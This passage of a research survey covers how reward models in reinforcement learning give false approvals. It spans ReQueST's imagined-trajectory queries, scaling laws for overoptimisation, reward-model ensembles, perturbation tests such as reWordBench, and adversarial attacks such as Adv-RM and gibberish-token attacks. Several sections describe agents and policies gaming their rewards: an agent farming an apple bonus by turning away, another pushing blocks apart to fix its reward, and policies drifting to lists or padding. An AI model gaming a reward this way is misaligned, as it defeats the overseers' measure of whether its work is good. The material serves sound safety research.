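The other queries target different errors. Uncertainty queries can find cases where there are too few labels to determine the reward, but they miss mistakes that all the reward models share. (Later work on text also used disagreement between reward models to guide a search.) Novelty queries can find these shared mistakes because they ignore the scores, though they may use many labels on behaviour that is merely odd. Queries for the lowest predicted reward supply examples of danger rather than look for false approvals. The reward model needs these examples to learn where danger begins, and recordings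 of careful behaviour contain few of them.

### A trap that ordinary data collection misses

In the first experiment, an agent in a two-dimensional square had to reach a goal region near the bottom-left corner and avoid a trap near the top-right. Training episodes started in the bottom-left corner, at (0, 0), and test episodes in the top-right, at (1, 1).

Suppose a developer collects labels by letting an agent act in the training environment, and the agent starts close to the goal. It finds the goal almost immediately and has no reason to explore further, so all the labels come from one corner of the square and none of them is "unsafe". A reward model could predict every held-out label from that corner correctly without learning anything about the trap. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) includes a map of one such model's scores. The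 model had no penalty for the trap, and its goal region had the wrong boundaries. An agent that starts in the opposite corner and relies on this model has no reason to steer around the trap.

ReQueST can get labels for the trap without sending an agent there. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0 in this task, so an imagined trajectory could cover any part of the square. Novelty queries favour places without labels, which at first include the top-right corner. Once the user has labelled steps in the trap unsafe, the reward model can predict a penalty there. Queries for the lowest predicted reward then tend to return to the area and help to locate its edges. Queries for the highest predicted reward can do the same for places that the model wrongly classifies as part of the goal.

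In the test, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes, and its crash rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero as the number of queries grew. Leike and Reddy compared ReQueST with two kinds of methods adapted from earlier work. One collected random trajectories, and the other let an agent pursue the current reward model's highest scores. Agents trained with these methods never reached the goal and crashed in about 70% to 90% of episodes. The second method also searched for high predicted reward, but it started from the usual point in the training environment, so it kept finding the real goal. When training and test episodes had the same starting conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, so its advantage came from covering places that ordinary data collection missed.

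In Car Racing, the agent sees images and has to cover as much new road as possible while avoiding the grass. ReQueST's score peaked at nearly 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000. Here λ was infinite, so every query had to follow the environment model. Leike and Reddy found that the best balance between realistic and informative queries differed between the two tasks, probably because any point in a square has a correct label, however the agent got there, but an implausible image may not show anything recognisable. With λ set low in Car Racing, the novelty query moved towards the white void at the edge of the map.

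Leike and Reddy also tried leaving out some of the four query types. Each type's usefulness depended on the task and on how much data they had already collected, so the experiments do not show that the search for false approvals was the main cause of the improvement.

Both experiments used simulated users. A program generated the labels from the task's true reward function, so the labels were always correct, even for situations that could never occur. The results show that the search could find errors in a reward model, but not whether people could recognise those errors in an imagined scene.

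### A 3D test with human labellers

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST at DeepMind with human contractors. The agent saw a small arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward signal that an ordinary learning agent would receive, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe.

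Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena as carefully as they could, producing about 15,000 trajectories for training the environment model. Labelling took another 10 hours. A contractor watched 50-frame clips and drew a curve over each one showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips showed random behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on those curves and used it to synthesise 200 more trajectories, half to maximise predicted reward and half to minimise it. They did not use uncertainty or novelty queries.

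In the arena with the open edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. All of ReQueST's falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. The ordinary agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes.

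In the arena with the red blocks, the ordinary agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value for the rest of the episode. It ate hardly any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. The contractors had labelled contact with the blocks as bad, and ReQueST's agent relied on their judgments rather than on the signal from the blocks.

As in the simpler tasks, the main result was that a reward model could learn about a danger from imagined approaches to it, labelled by real people. To test this more strictly, Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a safety violation, retrained the environment model and collected new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, partly because the edge was visible before the agent reached it and contractors gave the lowest rating as soon as the agent came too close. Some dangers have no visible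 lead-up, such as when a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor lets go.

The simple labels transferred less well. When labellers could choose only good, neutral or unsafe, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed one being eaten.

No comparison removed only the 200 synthesised trajectories. The 3D test therefore shows that the whole procedure works in this arena, but not how much the search for the reward model's errors contributed.

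### An exploit that the queries did not cover

To plan, the deployed agent imagined 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long, and chose the one with the highest total reward, which is best-of-n selection with n = 128. It carried out the first 50 steps and then planned again, so it considered 18 × 128 = 2,304 imagined trajectories in a full 900-step episode. Rahtz and colleagues had synthesised only 200 for labelling, although they had used gradients to push those towards extreme scores.

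The agent's total reward also included a bonus that the queries had left out. The curves rated how close the agent was to an apple, so an agent guided by them alone would walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps. They meant this to detect an apple disappearing as the agent ate it. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it could then repeat this.

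The reward model may have scored each image in this sequence correctly, with a high score near the apple and a low score facing away from it. The false approval came from the rule that combined the scores. The search synthesised queries that maximised or minimised only the reward model's output, so it did not target this trick. Such a search needs to target the full score the agent will pursue, including any bonuses programmers add by hand.

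### What the environment model can depict

The environment model produced small images in which apples appeared and disappeared, and long sequences sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. If the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, the model placed them in arbitrary positions, so the researchers changed the agent's starting points to keep the blocks visible. The reward model's scores fluctuated along with the apples, which made it hard to tell whether a strange score came from the reward model or from a flaw in the image.

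Contractors labelling these images were told to draw a 0 if a clip was too blurry to understand and to treat a partly visible apple as absent. This was reasonable, but 0 was also the rating for looking at a blank wall, while danger received the lowest possible rating. If the environment model depicts an unfamiliar danger badly, the reward model will therefore learn from the labels that the danger is harmless.

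Rahtz and colleagues also had trouble telling when a reward model was good enough to deploy. Its error on held-out labels predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the labelled clips didn't represent the situations the agent would meet. They learned most by moving around the simulation by keyboard while watching a graph of the predicted reward, but this was too slow for comparing many models. They eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledged would not be an option for a real-world task.

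These environment models were not coherent or accurate enough for the ideal test, which is to run the agent for whole episodes in simulation and deploy it only if it behaves well. Later models are better. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) added hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside when told to shut it. The researchers recreated the scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. However, the simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The researchers were also looking for errors in the robot's policy rather than in a reward model, and people judged the videos.

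An environment model can also hide a false approval by wrongly predicting that a harmful plan will turn out well, so that the user sees a good outcome and approves the plan. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing environment models with human preferences, describes how a policy can exploit such mistakes to get high scores that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this problem is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding a weaker form of the problem.

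In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much less accurate a reward model is when it sees an imagined outcome instead of a recorded one. They took 384 starting points in simulated robot tasks, each with five possible action sequences of at most eight commands, or less than half a second of movement. A reward model that saw only the starting image, the instruction and the actions picked the best sequence 30% of the time. Adding an imagined video raised this to 33%, while adding a recording of the actual execution raised it to 51%.

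With imagined videos, the reward model scored a new sequence higher than the existing one in 310 cases, and the new one was worse in 219 of them. Most of these errors were small. Only 23 of the 310 met the researchers' definition of a serious overestimate, and the average quality of the chosen sequences rose slightly. The reference judgment came from a formula applied to the simulator's records, so these numbers measure errors in judging what the robot achieved, not in predicting what people would approve of.

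A search can also miss a danger that never occurs in the environment being searched. *CRED* (2026) varies both the environment and the trajectory when searching for informative comparisons to show a person. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, so it cannot detect that people care about something those features leave out.

ReQueST's experiments are better evidence about unfamiliar situations than about unfamiliar plans. The trap was in a part of the square that the training agent never visited, but a person could label a state there from the agent's position alone. In the 3D test, the reward model scored single images, and contractors saw only 50 frames at a time. Someone who watches a short clip can object to an agent standing too close to an edge, but may have no reason to object to a harmless-looking step in a plan that does damage much later. Finding a false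 approval of such a plan would require an environment model that predicts the plan's consequences correctly and a labeller who sees enough of the plan to understand them. Rahtz and colleagues also warn that future systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise.

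## Measuring how optimisation separates score from judgment, 2022–2025

ReQueST searched for a reward model's errors on purpose. Training a language model against a reward model carries out a similar search unintentionally. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Overrated answers that were rare at first can therefore become common, much as the Road Runner agent came to rely on the corner where the Blocker made mistakes.

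Nobody labels the outputs this search finds, so the developer sees only a rising score, which looks like progress whether or not the answers are improving. To find out where the score stops tracking human judgment, people have to judge outputs from many stages of optimisation, which takes a great many labels.

### A larger model in place of the human

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of human judges. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its scores served as the reference judgment. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models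 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. Other researchers, including Bukharin and colleagues, later used the same setup.

Both scores rose at first, but past a certain point the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. The gold score had no influence on the optimisation, so its fall means the policy was moving towards answers the proxy overrated. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

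### Two laws for the rise and fall

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the policy. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y written by π

If the policy has not changed, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. If every answer it now writes is twice as likely as before, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The distance d is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n selection, the researchers calculated the divergence from the number of candidates:

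KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

They found that two simple formulas describe the gold score R, measured from a starting value of 0:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimising, and β determines how quickly errors reduce that gain.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score is then d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. This peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 148 candidates.

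| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the first 10 candidates bring most of the benefit, and the gold score declines slowly after its peak. It would not return to zero until d = 4, at roughly 24 million candidates.

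The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 20 with the same invented constants. The real constants differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n chooses among outputs of the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy left by the previous step. The same divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

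Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) successfully applied that formula to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, which suggests that leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem.

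### Random error and unfamiliar answers

A proxy can disappoint without ever making the policy worse. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero. For answers with proxy score s, the expected gold score is

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. Half of the apparent gain is due to random error, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of error cannot explain a falling gold score.

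Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to out-of-distribution answers. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. On this interpretation, β measures how badly the proxy extrapolates, but the fitted curves show only average scores, not which features the proxy got wrong. The researchers also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for policies that could.

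### Larger models and more data

With the policy and data fixed, larger proxies extrapolated better. β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

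A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster, and gold scores for both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. In their setup, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

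The 2022 experiments did not establish exactly how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but M and √M fitted far worse.

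The theory also suggests that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M, because allowing more risks overoptimisation and allowing less leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. The derivation treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve, so a comparison provides no information about any answer outside it. This assumption cannot literally hold for the proxies, which learned to rank answers to 128 prompts absent from their training data. The formula describes how the benefit of data grows, but it does not explain how reward models generalise.

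### Ensembles as a defence

Another way to limit overoptimisation is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. The table applies these rules to two invented sets of scores for a bad answer.

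| Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two cautious rules catch an error that only one model makes. None of the rules catches an error that all five share.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, and in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With the cautious rules, best-of-n showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. With noisy labels, these rules raised the final gold score to about 75% above that of a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, the same rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

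Results with real human comparisons were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into a reward model five times. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining ranked the same answer first more often, but also tended to score each other's top-ranked answers too highly.

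The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models on summarising Reddit posts. The best-of-n summary chosen by a single reward model beat an unoptimised one for 85.3% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately.

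Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that every member of the ensemble shared. In the comparison data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

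Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises the argument. Averaging cancels independent errors, but if the members share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average rewards.

The choice of judge may partly explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. In a gold-and-proxy experiment, a proxy model's unjustified preference for lists does not count as an error if the gold model shares it. Gao and colleagues had named such correlations between the two models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judgments. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a related effect in reinforcement learning, where they found more overoptimisation after replacing their trained judge with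 a general language model that had not seen the comparison data.

### Changing the input by hand

A falling gold score indicates that something is wrong with the reward model but doesn't identify the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues had to examine the policies' outputs to find the lists and missing numbers. Other researchers started from a suspected weakness, altered inputs to expose it, and checked whether the scores changed as they should.

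Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested whether reward models can match an answer to its question. Their test, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and what ROM stand for. Given a question, the reward model should score its correct answer above the other question's answer. It should also score an answer higher when paired with the right question than with the other one. Guessing would succeed half the time.

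Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter language model picked the right answer 53.6% of the time and the right question 49.4% of the time. Three of the researchers, voting on a sample of 100 cases, scored 82.8% on the answers and 81.7% on the questions. The same reward models were right 75.6% of the time on ordinary held-out comparisons. Those comparisons pair two answers to the same question, so a model can often choose correctly by picking the one that looks better written, even if it makes little use of the question.

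Two general fixes, training with synonyms and averaging in the scores of similar training examples, raised the results only to 57.3% and 54.1%, respectively. Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model on examples in the contrast format and used it to train a chatbot. Human raters preferred this chatbot's answers in 42.2% of cases and those of a chatbot trained with the standard reward model in 31.1%. Its answers were more useful than the other chatbot's but hardly more factual.

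Contrast Instructions changes the meaning and checks that the score changes too. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, altering comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations imitate ordinary noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases. Others are more adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the wrong one.

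All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the more adversarial changes. RewardBench's mathematics questions were flawed because every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so part of the original accuracy had come from recognising the box. The changes also altered the ranking of the reward models. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

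As a repair, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They added this penalty to the training loss:

α × (score of the answer − score of its paraphrase)²

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The repair also helped against changes unrelated to paraphrasing. On difficult chat questions, the average loss of accuracy under all the changes fell from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7. Some of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the unaltered questions, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, but accuracy on the altered ones still rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, accuracy on the altered questions fell slightly, from 75.3% to 73.1%, so a smaller drop between unaltered and altered questions doesn't always mean a better reward model. Other researchers have since used the test to compare repairs, for example in *Robust Reward Modeling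 via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

### Format and the training data

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of formatting. They made 200 pairs for each pattern, such as bold text, by taking answers that contained the pattern and removing only that. Each model then compared the two versions. A model unaffected by format would choose the formatted version about half the time. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model chose the formatted version.

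| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several known biases. They did not target formatting, and the model's preference for lists grew stronger.

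Very little data was enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%. Policies trained against biased reward models then used more bold text and lists, especially when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. Removing affected examples to correct the bias discarded 57% of the comparisons and made the reward model less accurate. An extra term in the training loss, which separated format from quality, brought the preference for formatted answers close to 50% with little loss of accuracy. Researchers were still finding such biases in reward models in 2026.

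Bold text may help readers, and human raters also tended to favour answers that used it, so a preference for it is not necessarily a mistake. The preference produces a false approval when it outweighs a difference in substance. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 preferred the worse answer because of its formatting, but their main figures compare answers with identical content, so they do not measure how often this happens.

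The human labels can also be at fault. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic and a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on them. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model still scored the answer the human had rejected above the one they had chosen. In 8% of the pairs, an earlier version of the model had ranked the answers as the human did, but training reversed the order.

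Revel and colleagues then had GPT-4 label each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels did not separate the two answers in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, its labels matched the human's choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those that the reward model had ranked wrongly both times. Many of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be careless or debatable human choices, although the two models could also share a bias. When the researchers had another language model rewrite a sample of the answers in a different tone, the reward model's agreement with the humans fell from 74% to 71%. It made more errors when the rewrite removed a positive tone from the preferred answer.

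### Failures that nobody thought to test

In all of these tests, people decided in advance what to vary. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their audit has no systematic way to discover which irrelevant features a reward model has learned. Wu and colleagues note that there are always more changes to try. They designed their changes without any particular reward model in mind, and expected attacks tailored to one model to do more damage.

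The tests also make small changes to existing answers, while a policy under optimisation can move much further from the training data. For example, reinforcement learning produced the summaries that left out numbers without anyone having suspected that a reward for factual accuracy might favour saying less. A tester could have deleted the numbers from ordinary summaries and compared the scores, but only after suspecting this weakness.

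## Training an adversary against a reward model, 2025–2026

Ordinary optimisation can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test, but it is a slow way to find false approvals because many of its high-scoring answers are good. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues designed a more direct search called Adv-RM. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy, rewarding it for answers that score well on the target reward model but are probably bad.

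*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a similar search in 2016, with people judging the results. In Adv-RM, a second reward model scores the attacks during training, and people check only a small sample afterwards.

### A reward with two cases

The adversarial policy starts as an ordinary chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each answer, the target reward model gives a score R₁ and the second reward model gives a score R₂. Bukharin and colleagues rescale both so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The threshold T(x) is the average target score of the chatbot's ordinary answers to prompt x. The adversarial policy's reward is then

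- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x)
- R₁ − C otherwise

The weight λ was between 8 and 12. The constant C is meant to ensure that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The appendix gives C as −25, but subtracting −25 would raise the reward, so the intended penalty was presumably 25.

Suppose λ = 10, the penalty is 25 and the threshold is 0.2. The table gives the reward for four invented answers, and what it would be if λ were 1.

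| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Reward, λ = 10 | Reward, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | −3.5 | 0.1 |
| Good answer with an inflated target score | 4.5 | 1.0 | −5.5 | 3.5 |
| Gibberish that only the target overrates | 0.6 | −2.5 | 25.6 | 3.1 |
| Gibberish that both models score low | −2.0 | −3.0 | −27.0 | −27.0 |

With λ = 10, the policy earns by far the most for gibberish that only the target overrates. With λ = 1, it would earn slightly more for the good answer with the inflated score, which is not a false approval. Without the threshold, the gibberish in the last row, which the target already scores low, would earn −2 + 30 = 28, more than any other answer in the table.

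When training ends, a filter selects the successful attacks from all the answers the policy wrote during training. It keeps an answer if the target's score is above the threshold and R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. With λ = 10, that standard deviation is roughly 10, so the gibberish in the third row is about 2.6 standard deviations above average and passes.

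Bukharin and colleagues tested each component, using a gold reward model as the reference judgment. Under their stricter test, which requires an unusually low gold score, 93% of attacks on the training prompts succeeded. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights for the two reward models, and zero without the threshold.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

The next targets were three reward models that scored near the top of RewardBench at the time. For comparison, the researchers ran TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms, and a policy they had trained too long against the target. An attack succeeded if the target scored one answer above another but the judge preferred the lower-scoring one. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

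| Target and attack | Human raters | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Skywork 27B, synonyms | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Skywork 27B, overtrained policy | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, synonyms | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, overtrained policy | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
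| Nemotron 340B, synonyms | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| Nemotron 340B, overtrained policy | 18 | 23 | 19 |

Four human annotators judged about 50 pairs for each method, without knowing which method had produced them, and could call two answers equally good. The standard errors are 5 to 6 percentage points, so the results for the two Nemotron models are too close to rank. The gap between Adv-RM and the other attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

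The LLM judges were less consistent. On Llama-Nemotron 70B, human raters confirmed 83% of the Adv-RM attacks, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which required a judge to prefer the same answer whichever came first. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that adversarial answers may fool the judges. Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron both come from the Llama family, so they may share weaknesses, though the experiment doesn't test that. DeepSeek-R1 erred in the opposite direction on the synonym attacks, confirming two to three times as many as the human raters did. If Llama 405B had been the only judge, Llama-Nemotron would have looked much harder to fool than the other two targets.

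The adversarial policy found a different weakness in each target reward model without being told what to try. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward long text with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron 340B sometimes overrated answers with no punctuation.

Attacks rarely worked on a reward model other than the one they were trained against. Transfer was weak in some cases involving the Skywork model and absent between the two Nemotron models. A list of known failures from one reward model is therefore a poor test of another, and a developer who changes reward models needs to repeat the search.

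The success rates are for attacks that the method searched for. They do not measure how often an ordinary policy would write such answers, or how many blind spots the adversarial policy missed.

### When disagreement signals a bad answer

Adv-RM relies on the second reward model being right when it disagrees with the target. Bukharin and colleagues checked this by measuring how disagreement between the two models correlated with the gold score. For ordinary chatbot answers, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. For adversarial answers it was −0.70, so answers with more disagreement tended to be worse. The target's scores were similar in the two sets, so they do not explain the difference.

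A likely reason is that disagreement between two reward models does not show which one is wrong. If the target and the second model score one ordinary answer at 0.8 and 0.3, and another at 0.3 and 0.8, the gap is 0.5 both times and gives no evidence about which answer is better. In the adversarial set, the target's score is always fairly high, so the gap is large only when the second model's score is very low, as with scores of 0.8 and −3. If the second model is usually right about very bad answers, the gap tracks quality.

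This also suggests why penalising disagreement between reward models during ordinary policy training, as some ensemble methods do, has limited benefits. Most of the disagreement on ordinary answers is noise, which the penalty adds to the reward. Disagreement is more useful for finding extreme cases than for grading ordinary answers.

Adv-RM misses answers that both reward models overrate, and its search moves away from them. Suppose a flattering but wrong answer scores 1.5 on both models. With λ = 10, the adversarial policy's reward is 1.5 − 15 = −13.5, so training makes the policy less likely to flatter. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss errors common to all the reward models. The preference for lists that the ensembles of 2023 shared would be one such error.

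Other methods ensure that the answer is bad without using a second reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes an attack in which a policy writes an ordinary answer and a fixed mapping replaces each token (a word or part of a word) with an unrelated one. The target scores the resulting gibberish, and the policy learns from that score alone. The researchers attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Before training, about 1% of the scrambled answers scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. After training, all 800 did, averaging 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5.

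Sequences of random tokens scored −3.4 on average and never beat GPT-5's answers. The reward model therefore handled most gibberish correctly and failed on particular patterns that only a search was likely to find. The attack also ran without a KL penalty, so a policy that must stay close to its starting point might never reach those patterns. The attack produces only gibberish, so it cannot find readable wrong answers, which would be harder for people to notice.

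In mathematics, an answer key can settle which outputs are bad. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains an adversary against models that check reasoning one step at a time. A generator alters a correct step to make it wrong and tries to get the checker to accept it, while the checker learns to classify steps as valid or invalid. The rewards for both depend on whether the step is actually valid. They are trained together because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to fall behind as the problem-solving model improves and its errors become subtler.

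### Steering a policy word by word

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the policy that wrote an answer as evidence of the answer's quality. One policy learns from human comparisons and tends to write answers that people prefer. Another learns from the same comparisons with every choice reversed, so it tends to write answers that people reject. The reward model then steers each policy towards text that the reward model itself scores wrongly.

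REFORM builds an answer token by token. At each step, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each one added. To find a false approval, REFORM uses the policy with the reversed preferences, π⁻, and picks the token v that maximises

r(x, text so far + v) + α log π⁻(v | x, text so far)

Here r is the reward model's score and α sets how much weight to give to likely wording. REFORM also looks for good answers with wrongly low scores. For these it uses the ordinary policy, π⁺, and the published objective is to pick the token that minimises

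r(x, text so far + v) + α log π⁺(v | x, text so far)

The plus sign in the second formula appears to be a mistake. Suppose two tokens would both get a reward score of 1, and the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. With α = 1, the printed formula gives 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 for the likely token and 1 − 3.00 = −2.00 for the unlikely one. Minimising it selects the unlikely token, although Pathmanathan and Huang added the log-probability term to keep the text fluent. With a minus sign, the values are 1.69 and 4.00, so the search selects the likely token. The first formula needs no correction because REFORM maximises it.

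The search uses the reward model to score partial answers, although it was trained to score complete ones. Earlier work had found that this approximation works well enough in practice. It also saves a lot of computation, since the alternative is to estimate how every possible continuation would score.

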